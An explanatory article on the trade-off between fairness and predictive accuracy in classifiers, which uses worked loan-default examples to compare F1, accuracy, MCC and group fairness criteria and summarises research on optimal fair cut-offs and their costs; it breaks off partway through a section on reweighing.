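# The fairness-accuracy trade-off in algorithmic decision systems: when fairness interventions lower F1 score and when they do not

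## What do F1 score, group fairness and fairness intervention mean?

The fairness-accuracy trade-off is the loss of predictive performance that can occur when developers change an algorithmic decision system to treat groups of people more equally. These systems use people's records to classify them, and someone then acts on the prediction. For example, a bank might predict which borrowers will default, a court might predict which defendants will reoffend, and a hospital might predict which patients need follow-up.

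Much of the public argument about these systems goes back to *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which examined the scores that COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending, had assigned to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The program made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate. But it wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and it more often wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

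Researchers have since developed many methods for narrowing such gaps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 of them in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, and describe a widespread belief that these methods often improve fairness but reduce performance. "Performance" can mean accuracy, F1 score or many other measures, and "fairness" also has several definitions. A small invented example can illustrate the main definitions.

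### A loan-default classifier

Suppose a bank has lent money to 1,000 people, half in group A and half in group B, and a classifier has predicted who will default. A borrower who defaults is a *positive*, and one the classifier predicts will default is *flagged*. Once the bank knows who repaid, it can sort the borrowers into a confusion table.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters, flagged (true positives, TP) | 30 | 80 | 110 |
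| Defaulters, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Repayers, flagged (false positives, FP) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Repayers, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 430 | 360 | 790 |

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who default. It is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, so the *base-rate gap* is 10 percentage points. The gap is distinct from rarity, since defaults could be rare in both groups with no gap, or common in both with a wide one.

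| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all decisions that are correct, (TP + TN) / everyone | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Precision | share of flagged people who are positives, TP / (TP + FP) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Recall | share of positives who are flagged, TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| False positive rate | share of repayers who are flagged, FP / (FP + TN) | 0.044 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
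| Selection rate | share of the group that is flagged | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A bank can raise recall simply by flagging more people, usually at the price of precision. F1 score puts both into one number, 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall). Write P for the number of positives. Then 1/precision equals (TP + FP)/TP, 1/recall equals P/TP, and the expression reduces to

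F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + P),

which is twice the number of defaulters caught, divided by the number of people flagged plus the number of defaulters. For this bank that is 220 / (170 + 150), or 0.69. A harmonic mean stays near the smaller of its two inputs. If the bank flagged all 1,000 borrowers, recall would be 1 and precision 0.15; their ordinary average would be 0.58, but F1 would be only 0.26.

The overall F1 is an average of the two groups' scores, weighted by each group's number of flagged people plus its number of positives. This sum is 100 for group A and 220 for group B, so group B carries 69% of the weight even though it has half of the borrowers. Accuracy weights the two groups equally, so a change in the decisions about one group can affect the two measures quite differently.

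### Gaps between groups

Group fairness criteria compare rates like these across groups. *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates; here they are 24% and 10%, a gap of 14 points. *Equal opportunity* requires equal recall; here it is 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. *Equalized odds* requires equal recall and equal false positive rates; here the false positive rates differ by 5.6 points.

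There are different ways to combine the two gaps in equalized odds into one number. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the fairness assessment library Fairlearn, uses the larger gap, which gives 20 points for the bank. Chen and colleagues average the two gaps, which gives 12.8 points.

The equal opportunity gap also depends on which class is treated as positive. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which proposed both equal opportunity and equalized odds, counted repayment as the positive outcome so that people who pay back their loans would have an equal chance of getting one. Under that definition, the classifier does not flag 95.6% of repayers in group A and 90% in group B, so the equal opportunity gap is 5.6 points instead of 20. This is arguably the better version for loan applicants, since those with a grievance are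 the ones who would have repaid but were refused. The choice of positive class does not affect equalized odds, which covers both defaulters and repayers.

Demographic parity can be similarly misleading when it is measured as a ratio of selection rates instead of a difference. The ratio is 0.42 for the flagging rates but 0.84 for the approval rates, which are 76% and 90%. A popular rule of thumb requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so the same decisions fail if we compare flagging rates and pass if we compare approval rates. Fairlearn traces the rule to US federal employment law and rejects its use elsewhere. Demographic parity also does not depend on who actually defaults. For example, a company satisfies it by hiring from two groups at the same rate, even if it chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other.

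### What F1 leaves out

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, which here are the 790 repayers the classifier correctly did not flag. Suppose the bank adds 9,000 borrowers, half in each group, who all repay and are not flagged. Accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, while F1 stays at 0.69 and the recall gap stays at 20 points. The demographic parity gap shrinks from 14 points to 1.4, even though the decisions about the original 1,000 borrowers have not changed.

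F1 still responds to false alarms. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) points out that once the number of positives is fixed, only two of the four cells can vary independently. On a fixed set of borrowers, every lost true negative therefore becomes a false positive, which F1 counts in its denominator. If the classifier wrongly flags ten more repayers, F1 drops from 0.69 to 0.67 whether the bank has 1,000 borrowers or 10,000, while accuracy drops by one percentage point in the small bank and a tenth of a point in the large one.

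Whether it is reasonable for F1 to ignore true negatives depends on the use. *F* (2020), a paper on a transformation of the F-measure, accepts this for fraud detection and document retrieval, where true negatives are numerous and of little interest. In lending, though, each true negative is a person who got a loan. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures against two criteria: the correct probabilities should give the best expected score, and the measure should either describe statistical performance or weigh the costs of errors properly. F1 was the only measure to fail both.

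They also describe a case in which F1 fell while the model got better. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and its estimates were too low for 894 new patients. The researchers corrected the probabilities without changing the ranking of the patients. The correction improved every measure whose expected score is best only when the probabilities are correct, but it markedly worsened summary measures of the yes-or-no decisions, including F1 and accuracy. A drop in F1 therefore does not by itself prove that an intervention has damaged a system.

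F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If the bank treats repayment as the positive outcome, the 790 become true positives and F1 is 1,580 / 1,680, or 0.94, with the same decisions and 100 errors. A bank that expected everybody to repay would have an F1 of 0.92 with repayment as the positive class and 0 with default as the positive class. In scikit-learn, the library most people use, the "binary" option of `sklearn.metrics.f1_score` reports F1 only for the class that the user names as positive.

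*Macro-F1* is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, here 0.81, so it removes the need to choose between the classes. It still depends on the base rate. According to *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper about language models that act as judges, a handful of errors on the majority class can shift macro-F1 drastically when positives are rare. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found two formulas in use under the name macro-F1. One averages the class F1 scores, and the other takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. For the bank they agree to within 0.002, but in other tables they can differ by as much as 0.5.

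The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between predictions and outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped. The bank's MCC is 0.63. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) gives an example with 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones. A classifier correctly identifies 90 of the sick patients but marks all 9 healthy ones as sick. Its F1 is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.90, but its MCC is −0.03, which better reflects its failure to identify any healthy patients.

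Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC to all scientific communities. Opitz does not recommend any single measure, and cautions that an additional error can sometimes raise MCC and that its value still changes with the base rate. For example, adding the 9,000 safe borrowers raises the bank's MCC from 0.63 to 0.68.

### Where interventions act

A *fairness intervention* is any change to data, training or decisions intended to reduce a measured gap between groups. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some records more weight than others. In-processing changes the training objective, either with a *fairness regulariser*, which adds a penalty on the gap to the training loss, or with a *fairness constraint*, which sets a hard limit on the gap. Post-processing changes the trained model's decisions but not the model itself, for example by using *group thresholds*, which are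 separate score cut-offs for each group.

### The trade-off claim

The claim that fairness lowers performance can be tested by training the same kind of model on the same records with and without a fairness intervention. The claim holds if the model with the intervention scores lower on a named performance measure when both are tested on held-out records.

Chen and colleagues note that most earlier studies of fairness methods measured performance only by accuracy. Those results cannot be assumed to hold for F1, because an intervention can raise one measure while lowering the other. Chen and colleagues used 11 measures: precision, recall and F1 for each class, accuracy, three macro averages and MCC. Their classes are "favourable" and "unfavourable" to the person concerned. In their census data the favourable class is an income above $50,000, which about a quarter of people have. In their German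 credit data it is good credit, which 70% have. A fall in F1 on the favourable class therefore concerns a minority in the census data and a majority in the credit data, where a model that calls everybody creditworthy already scores about 0.82.

The comparison model in that study is an average over 50 runs of the same algorithm with no intervention. This is the obvious baseline for an engineer deciding whether to use an intervention. Theorists who write about the trade-off often compare the best possible classifiers with and without a fairness constraint instead, so the loss they describe may differ from the loss measured in that study.

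For every run, Chen and colleagues shuffled each data set, trained on 70% of it and tested on the remaining 30%. The test records and their labels therefore come from the same source as the training data. If a bank's files misstate who defaulted, a drop in F1 on those files means that the predictions agree less with the files, but perhaps not less with what the borrowers did.

### Conflicts among fairness criteria

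The best-known theorems in this field concern conflicts among fairness criteria, which is a different claim from a loss of accuracy. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, took up the COMPAS dispute, in which Northpointe had defended its program on the ground that precision was equal for Black and white defendants. For any group with base rate p,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

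If a classifier has the same precision for two groups with different base rates, it cannot also have the same recall and the same false positive rate for both. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision meant unequal recall, unequal false positive rates or both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. Their three conditions are that a score of, say, 30% means a 30% chance of a positive outcome in each group, that actual positives have the same average score in both groups, and that actual negatives do too. All three can hold only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that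 demographic parity and equalized odds hold together only with equal base rates or a random classifier. In their invented mortgage example, 10% of young applicants and 33% of experienced ones repay on time. A classifier that preselects 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group meets both criteria, but its selections give no information about who will repay.

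## What loss is unavoidable when groups differ?

When a fairness intervention lowers accuracy, a better method would recover the part of the loss that comes from the developer's choice of method, but no method can recover the part that comes from differences between the groups. To measure the unrecoverable part, theorists assume that each person's true probability of being a positive is known, then compare the highest accuracy a classifier can reach with and without a limit on the gap between groups.

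### The best cut-offs

Suppose a bank knew each borrower's exact probability of default given their records and group. It would make the most correct decisions by flagging everyone whose probability is above 1/2, since flagging a borrower with a 70% probability is right 70% of the time. This rule, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, still makes errors, because some borrowers with a 70% probability repay. The 1/2 threshold assumes that both kinds of error matter equally. A bank that considers a missed default nine times as bad as a false alarm should use a threshold of 10%. Where defaults are rare, a threshold of 1/2 may flag almost nobody.

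Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, so let λ be the penalty per unit of gap between those rates. Flagging one more borrower whose probability is η changes the expected number of correct decisions by η − (1 − η), or 2η − 1. It also raises the selection rate of that borrower's group, and the increase is larger in a smaller group because each member is a larger share of it. If flagging the borrower widens the gap, the gain in accuracy must exceed the penalty for the extra gap. If it narrows the gap, some loss of accuracy is acceptable. Let p be the share of all borrowers who belong to the borrower's group. In the group with the higher selection rate, the best classifier flags a borrower when 2η − 1 > λ/p, or η > 1/2 + λ/(2p). In the other group, it flags a borrower when η > 1/2 − λ/(2p).

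Equal opportunity works similarly, except that flagging a borrower raises the group's recall only if the borrower defaults, so the adjustment is multiplied by η, the borrower's probability of default. For equal false positive rates, it is multiplied by 1 − η.

| Criterion | Cut for the group with the higher rate | Cut for the group with the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Demographic parity | 1/2 + λ/(2p) | 1/2 − λ/(2p) |
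| Equal opportunity | 1/(2 − λ/q) | 1/(2 + λ/q) |
| Equal false positive rates | (n + λ)/(2n + λ) | (n − λ)/(2n − λ) |

Here q is the share of all people who are in the given group and positive, and n is the share who are in that group and negative. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) states the first two constrained rules, and *FairRR* (2024), a paper on a pre-processing method, gives equivalent formulas for all three.

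The right λ is the smallest one that brings the gap within the tolerance. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) proves that if the unconstrained classifier already meets the tolerance for demographic parity, it remains the best one. Otherwise, the groups need different thresholds. With two groups of equal size and λ = 0.1, the parity thresholds are 0.60 for the group with the higher rate and 0.40 for the other. If the group with the higher rate makes up 80% of the population, the thresholds are about 0.56 and 0.25, because moving a large group's threshold changes more decisions. If many people score exactly at a threshold, the classifier has to flag a random fraction of them to hit the target. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) includes this randomisation in its version of the parity rule.

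These rules all assume that the classifier may use group membership. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, also solved the case where it may not. The cutoff then varies from person to person. Under parity, it rises with the probability, estimated from the person's other records, that they belong to the group with the higher selection rate.

### How closely outcome and group align

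Menon and Williamson also showed that each decision the constraint reverses lowers accuracy in proportion to the distance between that person's probability and the unconstrained threshold. Reversing the decision about a borrower with a 52% probability of default loses 0.04 correct decisions on average, while reversing it for a borrower with a 95% probability loses 0.90. The total loss is therefore small if reversing borderline decisions is enough to close the gap, and large if clear cases must be reversed too.

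Which of these happens depends on how closely outcome and group align, meaning how much the people likely to be positives overlap with the people likely to belong to one particular group. To make this precise, Menon and Williamson measure fairness by how badly the decisions would predict group membership. In the loan example, where the selection rates are 24% for group B and 10% for group A, guessing "group B" for every flagged borrower and "group A" for everyone else would be wrong for 76% of group B and 10% of group A. The average error is 43%, and 1 − 2 × 0.43 gives the 14-point gap in selection rates.

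They then plot the smallest possible loss against the amount of fairness required. The curve stays at zero up to the level of fairness that the unconstrained classifier already has, then keeps rising. In one of their illustrations, people lie evenly along a line from −1 to 1, everyone to the right of 0 is a positive, and everyone to the right of a point t belongs to the group. When t is 0, outcome and group coincide. As t moves to the right, they match for fewer people, and the part of the curve at zero gets longer. Beyond that part, the loss rises in a straight line, since each reversed decision misclassifies someone whose outcome is certain and adds the same loss. If the probability of being a positive instead rises gradually along the line, the curve bends, because the classifier can reverse the borderline decisions first.

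In *FACT*, Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) found the same dependence in synthetic data. They kept the features and outcomes the same and assigned group membership either at random or by the sign of one feature. Demographic parity reduced accuracy much less when the assignment was random.

### The base-rate gap

Alignment depends on the whole population, and a developer rarely knows it exactly. A cruder limit can be calculated from the base rates alone. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more.

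A group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate, because every flag too many or too few is an error. If both groups have the same selection rate, the distances from that rate to their base rates add up to at least the gap between the base rates. The two groups' error rates must therefore also add up to at least that gap.

Suppose a bank has a perfect predictor of default for two new groups of 1,000 borrowers each, with 500 defaulters in group C and 300 in group D. Without a constraint, it flags exactly the 800 defaulters, so accuracy and F1 are both 1. Under demographic parity, it must flag the same share of each group.

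| Selection rate in both groups | Defaulters missed in C | Repayers flagged in D | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.857 |
| 40% | 100 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 0 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.889 |

In each row the two error rates add up to 20 points, which equals the base-rate gap, so no classifier that satisfies parity can be more accurate. F1 rises because the number of defaulters caught grows from 600 to 800 while errors stay at 200. Accuracy is the same in every row, but the consequences are very different. At a selection rate of 30% the bank lends to 200 people who will default, and at 50% it refuses 200 people who would have repaid. Outside this range both measures are worse. Selection rates of 20% and 60% both give an accuracy of 0.80, with F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.80 respectively.

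The bound weights both groups equally regardless of size, so, as Zhao and Gordon point out, the overall error can be small even when the error for a minority group is large. Suppose group C has 1,900 borrowers and group D has 100, with the same base rates of 50% and 30%. The way to reach parity with the fewest errors is to flag half of each group, including 20 people in D who would have repaid. Overall accuracy and F1 are both 0.99, but the bank is wrong about a fifth of group D.

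*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) states a version for approximate parity, in which the two error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the remaining gap in selection rates. A bank that tolerates a 5-point difference between C and D still has to accept error rates that sum to at least 15 points.

Equal opportunity requires no loss in this example. The perfect predictor flags every defaulter in both groups, so recall is 1 in both. It also satisfies equalized odds because it flags no repayers. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that a perfect predictor also satisfies accuracy parity (equal error rates across groups), whatever the base rates.

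### What changes when prediction is imperfect

Zhao and Gordon's bound sets a minimum for the total error, not for the extra error that a constraint adds. A classifier with error rates of 20% and 15% in groups C and D is already well above that minimum, so the bound alone gives no reason to expect any loss from the constraint.

Suppose the bank's records sort borrowers into only three bands, with default probabilities of 80%, 40% and 0%. Group C has 500 borrowers in the top band, 250 in the middle and 250 at the bottom, while group D has 250, 250 and 500. The groups still have 500 and 300 defaulters. The most accurate unconstrained classifier flags only the top band. It catches 400 of the 500 defaulters in C (80% recall) and 200 of the 300 in D (67%). Equal opportunity requires equal recall, so imposing it would lower accuracy.

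| Constraint | Cheapest change to the decisions | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.825 | 0.774 |
| Equal opportunity | flag 100 people from D's middle band | 0.815 | 0.776 |
| Equalized odds | flag those 100 and 30 from D's bottom band | 0.800 | 0.762 |
| Demographic parity | flag all 250 people in D's middle band | 0.800 | 0.778 |

For equal opportunity, the formula gives cutoffs of 0.59 in C and 0.40 in D, at λ = 0.075. Nobody in C has a default probability between 0.50 and 0.59, so only decisions about D change. The bank now also flags 100 people from D's middle band, 40 of whom default. Recall reaches 80% in both groups, with 20 more errors in total.

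Equalized odds causes a larger loss because the records separate defaulters from repayers better in D than in C. After the first change, the false positive rate is 16% in D and 20% in C. Equalising the rates with the least loss means flagging 30 people in D who are certain to repay. This harms D without helping C, which is known as levelling down.

With imperfect prediction, equal opportunity therefore lowers accuracy more and demographic parity lowers it less. Parity lowers the perfect predictor's accuracy by 10 points and the imperfect predictor's by 2.5, because with the imperfect predictor the bank can reach parity by changing decisions about borderline people. The perfect predictor is still more accurate under parity, at 0.90 against 0.80. F1 rises slightly under two of the constraints because the formulas give the cutoffs that maximize accuracy, and maximizing F1 would mean flagging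 the middle band even without the constraints.

### Varying only the base-rate gap

Data sets with different base-rate gaps usually differ in many other ways. Shkabrii and colleagues avoided this problem in a controlled test in October 2026. They trained a classifier to tell from photographs of celebrities whether a person was smiling, with men and women as the groups. They resampled the photographs to vary the base-rate gap from 5 to 45 points while keeping the overall share of smiling people, the share of each gender, the sample size and all training settings fixed. Their fairness method, FairSplit, divides the network's internal features into a set that the classifier uses and a set that absorbs information about gender.

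The test measured performance by average precision and reported no F1 scores. Average precision averages precision over all levels of recall, so it does not depend on a particular cut-off. The figures below are percentages or percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Base-rate gap | Average precision, ordinary training | Average precision, FairSplit | Loss | Selection-rate gap, ordinary training | Selection-rate gap, FairSplit |
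|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 1.1 | 14.4 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| 35 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 3.9 | 35.4 | 17.4 |
| 45 | 98.0 | 91.3 | 6.7 | 45.7 | 20.3 |

The ordinary model is close to a perfect predictor, so its selection rates differ by almost exactly the base-rate gap. FairSplit removes about half of that difference in most rows. The loss grows about sevenfold from the first row to the last, but the difference removed also grows, from 3 points to 25. The loss per point removed stays between 0.14 and 0.27 and shows no steady trend. In this experiment, a wider base-rate gap led to a larger loss mainly because there was a larger difference to remove.

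The same paper also has a case where the base-rate gap did not force a loss in average precision. The task was to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive. The base rates for men and women differed by 40 points, but an ordinary model exaggerated this to a 52.8-point gap in selection rates. An older method, which trains the model against a second model that predicts gender, cut the selection-rate gap to 45.9 points, while average precision went from 84.5 to 84.9, a change within the noise. FairSplit cut the gap to 18.3 points, and average precision fell to 80.4. That fall partly reflects how the researchers chose the models. For each method, they took the setting with the smallest selection-rate gap among those that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision on validation data, and 80.4 is almost exactly 95% of 84.5.

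### Several criteria at once

The loss is much larger when a developer combines criteria. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, proved that if base rates differ, the best classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds is only as accurate as a constant prediction. Under equalized odds both groups have the same recall r and the same false positive rate f. A group with base rate b then has a selection rate of b × r + (1 − b) × f, so the selection rates of two groups differ by

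(base-rate gap) × (r − f).

Parity requires this to be zero, and if the base rates differ, r must equal f. That leaves only the random classifiers that Bargh and colleagues described. For groups C and D, where 40% of borrowers default, the best accuracy under both criteria is 0.60, even with a perfect predictor. The bank reaches that accuracy by flagging nobody, which gives an F1 of 0. Flagging everybody gives an F1 of 0.57 and an accuracy of 0.40.

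The formula also shows how much it helps to allow a small gap in selection rates. When base rates differ by 12 points, as they do between Black and white defendants in the Broward County data, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly can have a difference of about 0.4 between r and f and still keep selection rates within 5 points of each other. Many useful classifiers have a difference between r and f no larger than that.

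Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, tested a tolerance of this kind, requiring selection rates, recall, false positive rates and precision all to be within 5 points across groups. They trained a neural network, adjusted its decisions on separate data, and repeated the procedure 50 times. They also computed an oracle, which chooses the best adjustment using the test labels, something no real method can do. On the COMPAS data, accuracy was 0.68 without any constraint and 0.62 for the oracle. On ACSIncome, a US income data set that they divided into five groups, it was 0.79 and 0.69. Their own method came within a point of the oracle on both. An existing method that aimed only at demographic parity scored 0.67 on COMPAS and 0.78 on ACSIncome, so parity alone lowered accuracy by about one point, compared with six to ten for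 the four criteria together.

Another test on ACSIncome dropped parity and equal false positive rates, and instead required recall, precision and the share of positives among unflagged people to be within 10 points across groups. The oracle's accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and its selection rates differed by 48 points between groups. These are limits for adjusting one trained network, and a better predictor might have lost less.

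### Estimating the best achievable trade-off

Developers working with real data do not know the true probabilities, so researchers have tried to estimate the Pareto frontier, the best achievable accuracy at each level of fairness. Kim and colleagues computed one estimate from each group's confusion table. On Adult, the census data for predicting income, it suggested that accuracy need not fall until the equalized odds gap is below about one point. However, this estimate allows any arithmetically possible set of counts, whether or not a model could produce them. Kim and colleagues also computed a stricter curve by randomly flipping an existing classifier's decisions, but Chai and colleagues showed that other methods can beat it, so it is not a true upper limit.

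Chai and colleagues search over the recall and true negative rate of each group. They cap overall accuracy at what ordinary training reaches, and each group's accuracy at that of the better of two models, one trained on everybody and one trained on that group alone. Under these limits, the best accuracy on COMPAS, Adult and a set of celebrity photographs barely falls as equalized odds is enforced more strictly, but it falls noticeably for demographic parity. They conclude that equalized odds does not inherently reduce accuracy.

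That conclusion is too strong, because the caps limit accuracy but do not guarantee that any cut-off on the model's scores produces the rates in question. In the three-band example, a recall of 0.675 and a true negative rate of 0.925 in both groups would keep accuracy at 0.80 for C and 0.85 for D, so the caps allow equalized odds without losing accuracy. Yet no classifier based on those records can reach these rates in group C, and the actual loss is 2.5 points. Chai and colleagues' method, which retrains a network's last layer with a separate adjustment for each group, also loses about as much accuracy under one criterion as under the other.

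| Data | Ordinary training | With equalized odds | With demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6% | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Adult | 85.2% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Celebrity photographs | 82.7% | 81.5% | 81.2% |

The remaining gaps in these tests were between 1 and 3 points. Chai and colleagues also derive a formula for the loss at exact equalized odds, assuming normally distributed scores. It gives a loss of 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on the photographs and 4.4 on Adult.

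Sharma and colleagues published a more direct approach in November 2026. For each person, it uses only a group label and a *soft label*, and does not need the person's records or a newly trained model. The soft label is an estimate of the probability that the person is a positive. Without a constraint, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of each person's probabilities of being a positive or a negative, averaged over everyone. In the three-band example, the smaller probability is 0.2 in the top band, 0.4 in the middle and 0 in the bottom. The average across everyone is 0.175, which matches the accuracy of 0.825.

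To add a constraint, the method splits the sample in two. It uses one half to estimate the group sizes and, for a given λ, the cutoff for each group. It uses the other half to estimate the error rate and the gap that these cutoffs would produce. It repeats this for different values of λ, halving the search interval each time, until it has traced the curve down to a gap near zero.

The estimate was tested on synthetic data with known probabilities, on images labelled by several people, and on Adult, with soft labels from a logistic regression. Averaged over five runs, the estimated minimum error was below the error of three established fairness methods in every comparison, and it varied least. A fourth method, which computes its own lower limit for demographic parity, often gave a lower value still, but it optimises a substitute objective and does not guarantee the best achievable curve. Several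 of the methods had errors well above the estimated minimum even with no fairness requirement, so part of the loss that seemed to come from fairness was probably due to weak prediction.

The estimated minimum error depends on the accuracy of the soft labels. If a model is overconfident, its probabilities lie too close to 0 and 1, and the estimate will be too low. Biased outcome records also distort it. Small groups are a problem because the guarantee for the parity cuts can require sixteen times as many people when a group's share of the population halves. The guarantee also covers only one fixed value of λ at a time, whereas the search picks its values from the data.

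## How does an intervention change F1, and why can accuracy move the other way?

A fairness intervention changes F1 and accuracy only by adding people to the flagged list or removing them from it. Some interventions do neither. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems in education, tested six methods on 42,138 predictions, and three of them changed no predictions for at least one of the attributes it examined. When an intervention does change the list, its effect on both measures depends on how many of the people added or removed are actual positives.

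### The marginal-precision rule

Suppose a bank flags k more borrowers, of whom m will default. The share m/k is the *marginal precision* of the change. Before the change, F1 was 2TP / (flagged + P). Afterwards it is

(2TP + 2m) / (flagged + P + k).

This is a weighted average of the old F1 and the fraction 2m/k. It is higher than the old F1 exactly when 2m/k is, so F1 rises when

marginal precision > F1/2.

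When an intervention changes k negative decisions to positive and m of the new decisions are correct, it adds m correct decisions and loses k − m, so accuracy rises only when marginal precision (m/k) is above 1/2. F1 rises when marginal precision is above half the original F1. Unless the classifier was already perfect, that limit is below 1/2, so a marginal precision between the two limits raises F1 and lowers accuracy.

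When the bank removes people from the list, F1 rises if marginal precision among them is below F1/2, and accuracy rises if that precision is below 1/2.

| Share of positives among the people moved | Adding them to the list | Removing them from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Below F1/2 | F1 falls, accuracy falls | F1 rises, accuracy rises |
| Between F1/2 and 1/2 | F1 rises, accuracy falls | F1 falls, accuracy rises |
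| Above 1/2 | F1 rises, accuracy rises | F1 falls, accuracy falls |

The bank with 1,000 borrowers has an F1 of 0.688, so flagging more borrowers raises F1 if more than 34.4% of them default, which is half of F1. If the bank flags ten more borrowers and four of them default, F1 rises to 0.691, but accuracy falls from 0.900 to 0.898 because the change corrects four errors and adds six.

Accuracy and F1 can move in opposite directions because they weigh false alarms differently. In accuracy, catching one more defaulter offsets one false alarm. In F1, it offsets (2 − F1)/F1 false alarms, which is 1.9 for this bank and would be 9 for a classifier with an F1 of 0.2.

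Many interventions add some people and remove others. F1 then rises when

positives added − positives removed > F1/2 × (people added − people removed),

and the condition for accuracy is the same with 1/2 in place of F1/2. If the list stays the same length, the right-hand side is zero in both cases, so F1 and accuracy move in the same direction.

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) report a case in *Reranking individuals* where F1 and accuracy moved in opposite directions. They trained a neural network on the Adult income data, and it predicted a high income for 24.7% of people, with an accuracy of 0.806. When they applied a pre-processing method that alters the input features so that they carry less information about gender, that share fell to 17.4% and accuracy rose to 0.825.

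F1 was not reported, but it can be estimated from these figures and the base rate of 23.9%, because the error rate is the sum of the shares of false positives and false negatives, and the selection rate minus the base rate is the false positive share minus the false negative share. F1 fell from about 0.60 to 0.58. Positives made up about 37% of the net reduction in the list, between the limits of 30% and 50%.

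### The cut-off that maximises F1

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are positives. With calibrated scores, the marginal precision of people who score s is s. The bank can therefore raise F1 by lowering its cut-off as long as the next borrowers score above half the current F1. The best cut-off equals half the F1 that the bank achieves with it.

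*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* proves this by dividing the range of scores into thin slices and comparing F1 with a slice flagged and unflagged. Sumpter (2026), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, gets the same result in a few lines by setting the derivative of 2TP / (flagged + P) to zero. The first proof also covers scores that are not calibrated. In that case, the classifier with the highest F1 flags a slice if the slice's ratio of positives to negatives is at least TP / (TP + FP + FN), with the counts taken from that classifier.

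The best cut-off for F1 is therefore never above 0.5, the usual cut-off. In the example with three bands of borrowers, flagging only the top band gave an F1 of 0.774. The middle band has a 40% probability of default, which is above half that F1 (0.387), so flagging it too raises F1 to 0.780, but lowers accuracy from 0.825 to 0.775.

The cut-off also depends on who else is in the data. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* describes a person with a 10% probability of being a positive. The F1-maximising rule flags this person if everybody else has a lower probability, but not if many others each have a 50% probability, because the best F1 is then close to 2/3 and the cut-off is 1/3. If the scores contain no information, flagging everybody gives the best expected F1.

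Sumpter points out that F1 is also flat near its maximum, so the set of people flagged can change a lot with little effect on F1. He trained a logistic regression on half of Adult and tested it on the other half, which contained 5,844 people with high incomes. A cut-off that flagged that many people gave an F1 of 0.68, and a lower one that flagged 8,305 gave 0.69. His figures imply that about 35% of the additional 2,461 people were positives, which is almost exactly half of F1. Lowering the cut-off reduced accuracy by about three percentage points.

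### Reweighing

Reweighing gives each training record the weight

(share of people in its group × share of people with its outcome) / (share of people with both).

For the bank, where the base rates are 10% and 20%, the weights are as follows.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, defaulters | 50 | 1.50 | 75 |
| Group A, repayers | 450 | 0.94 | 425 |
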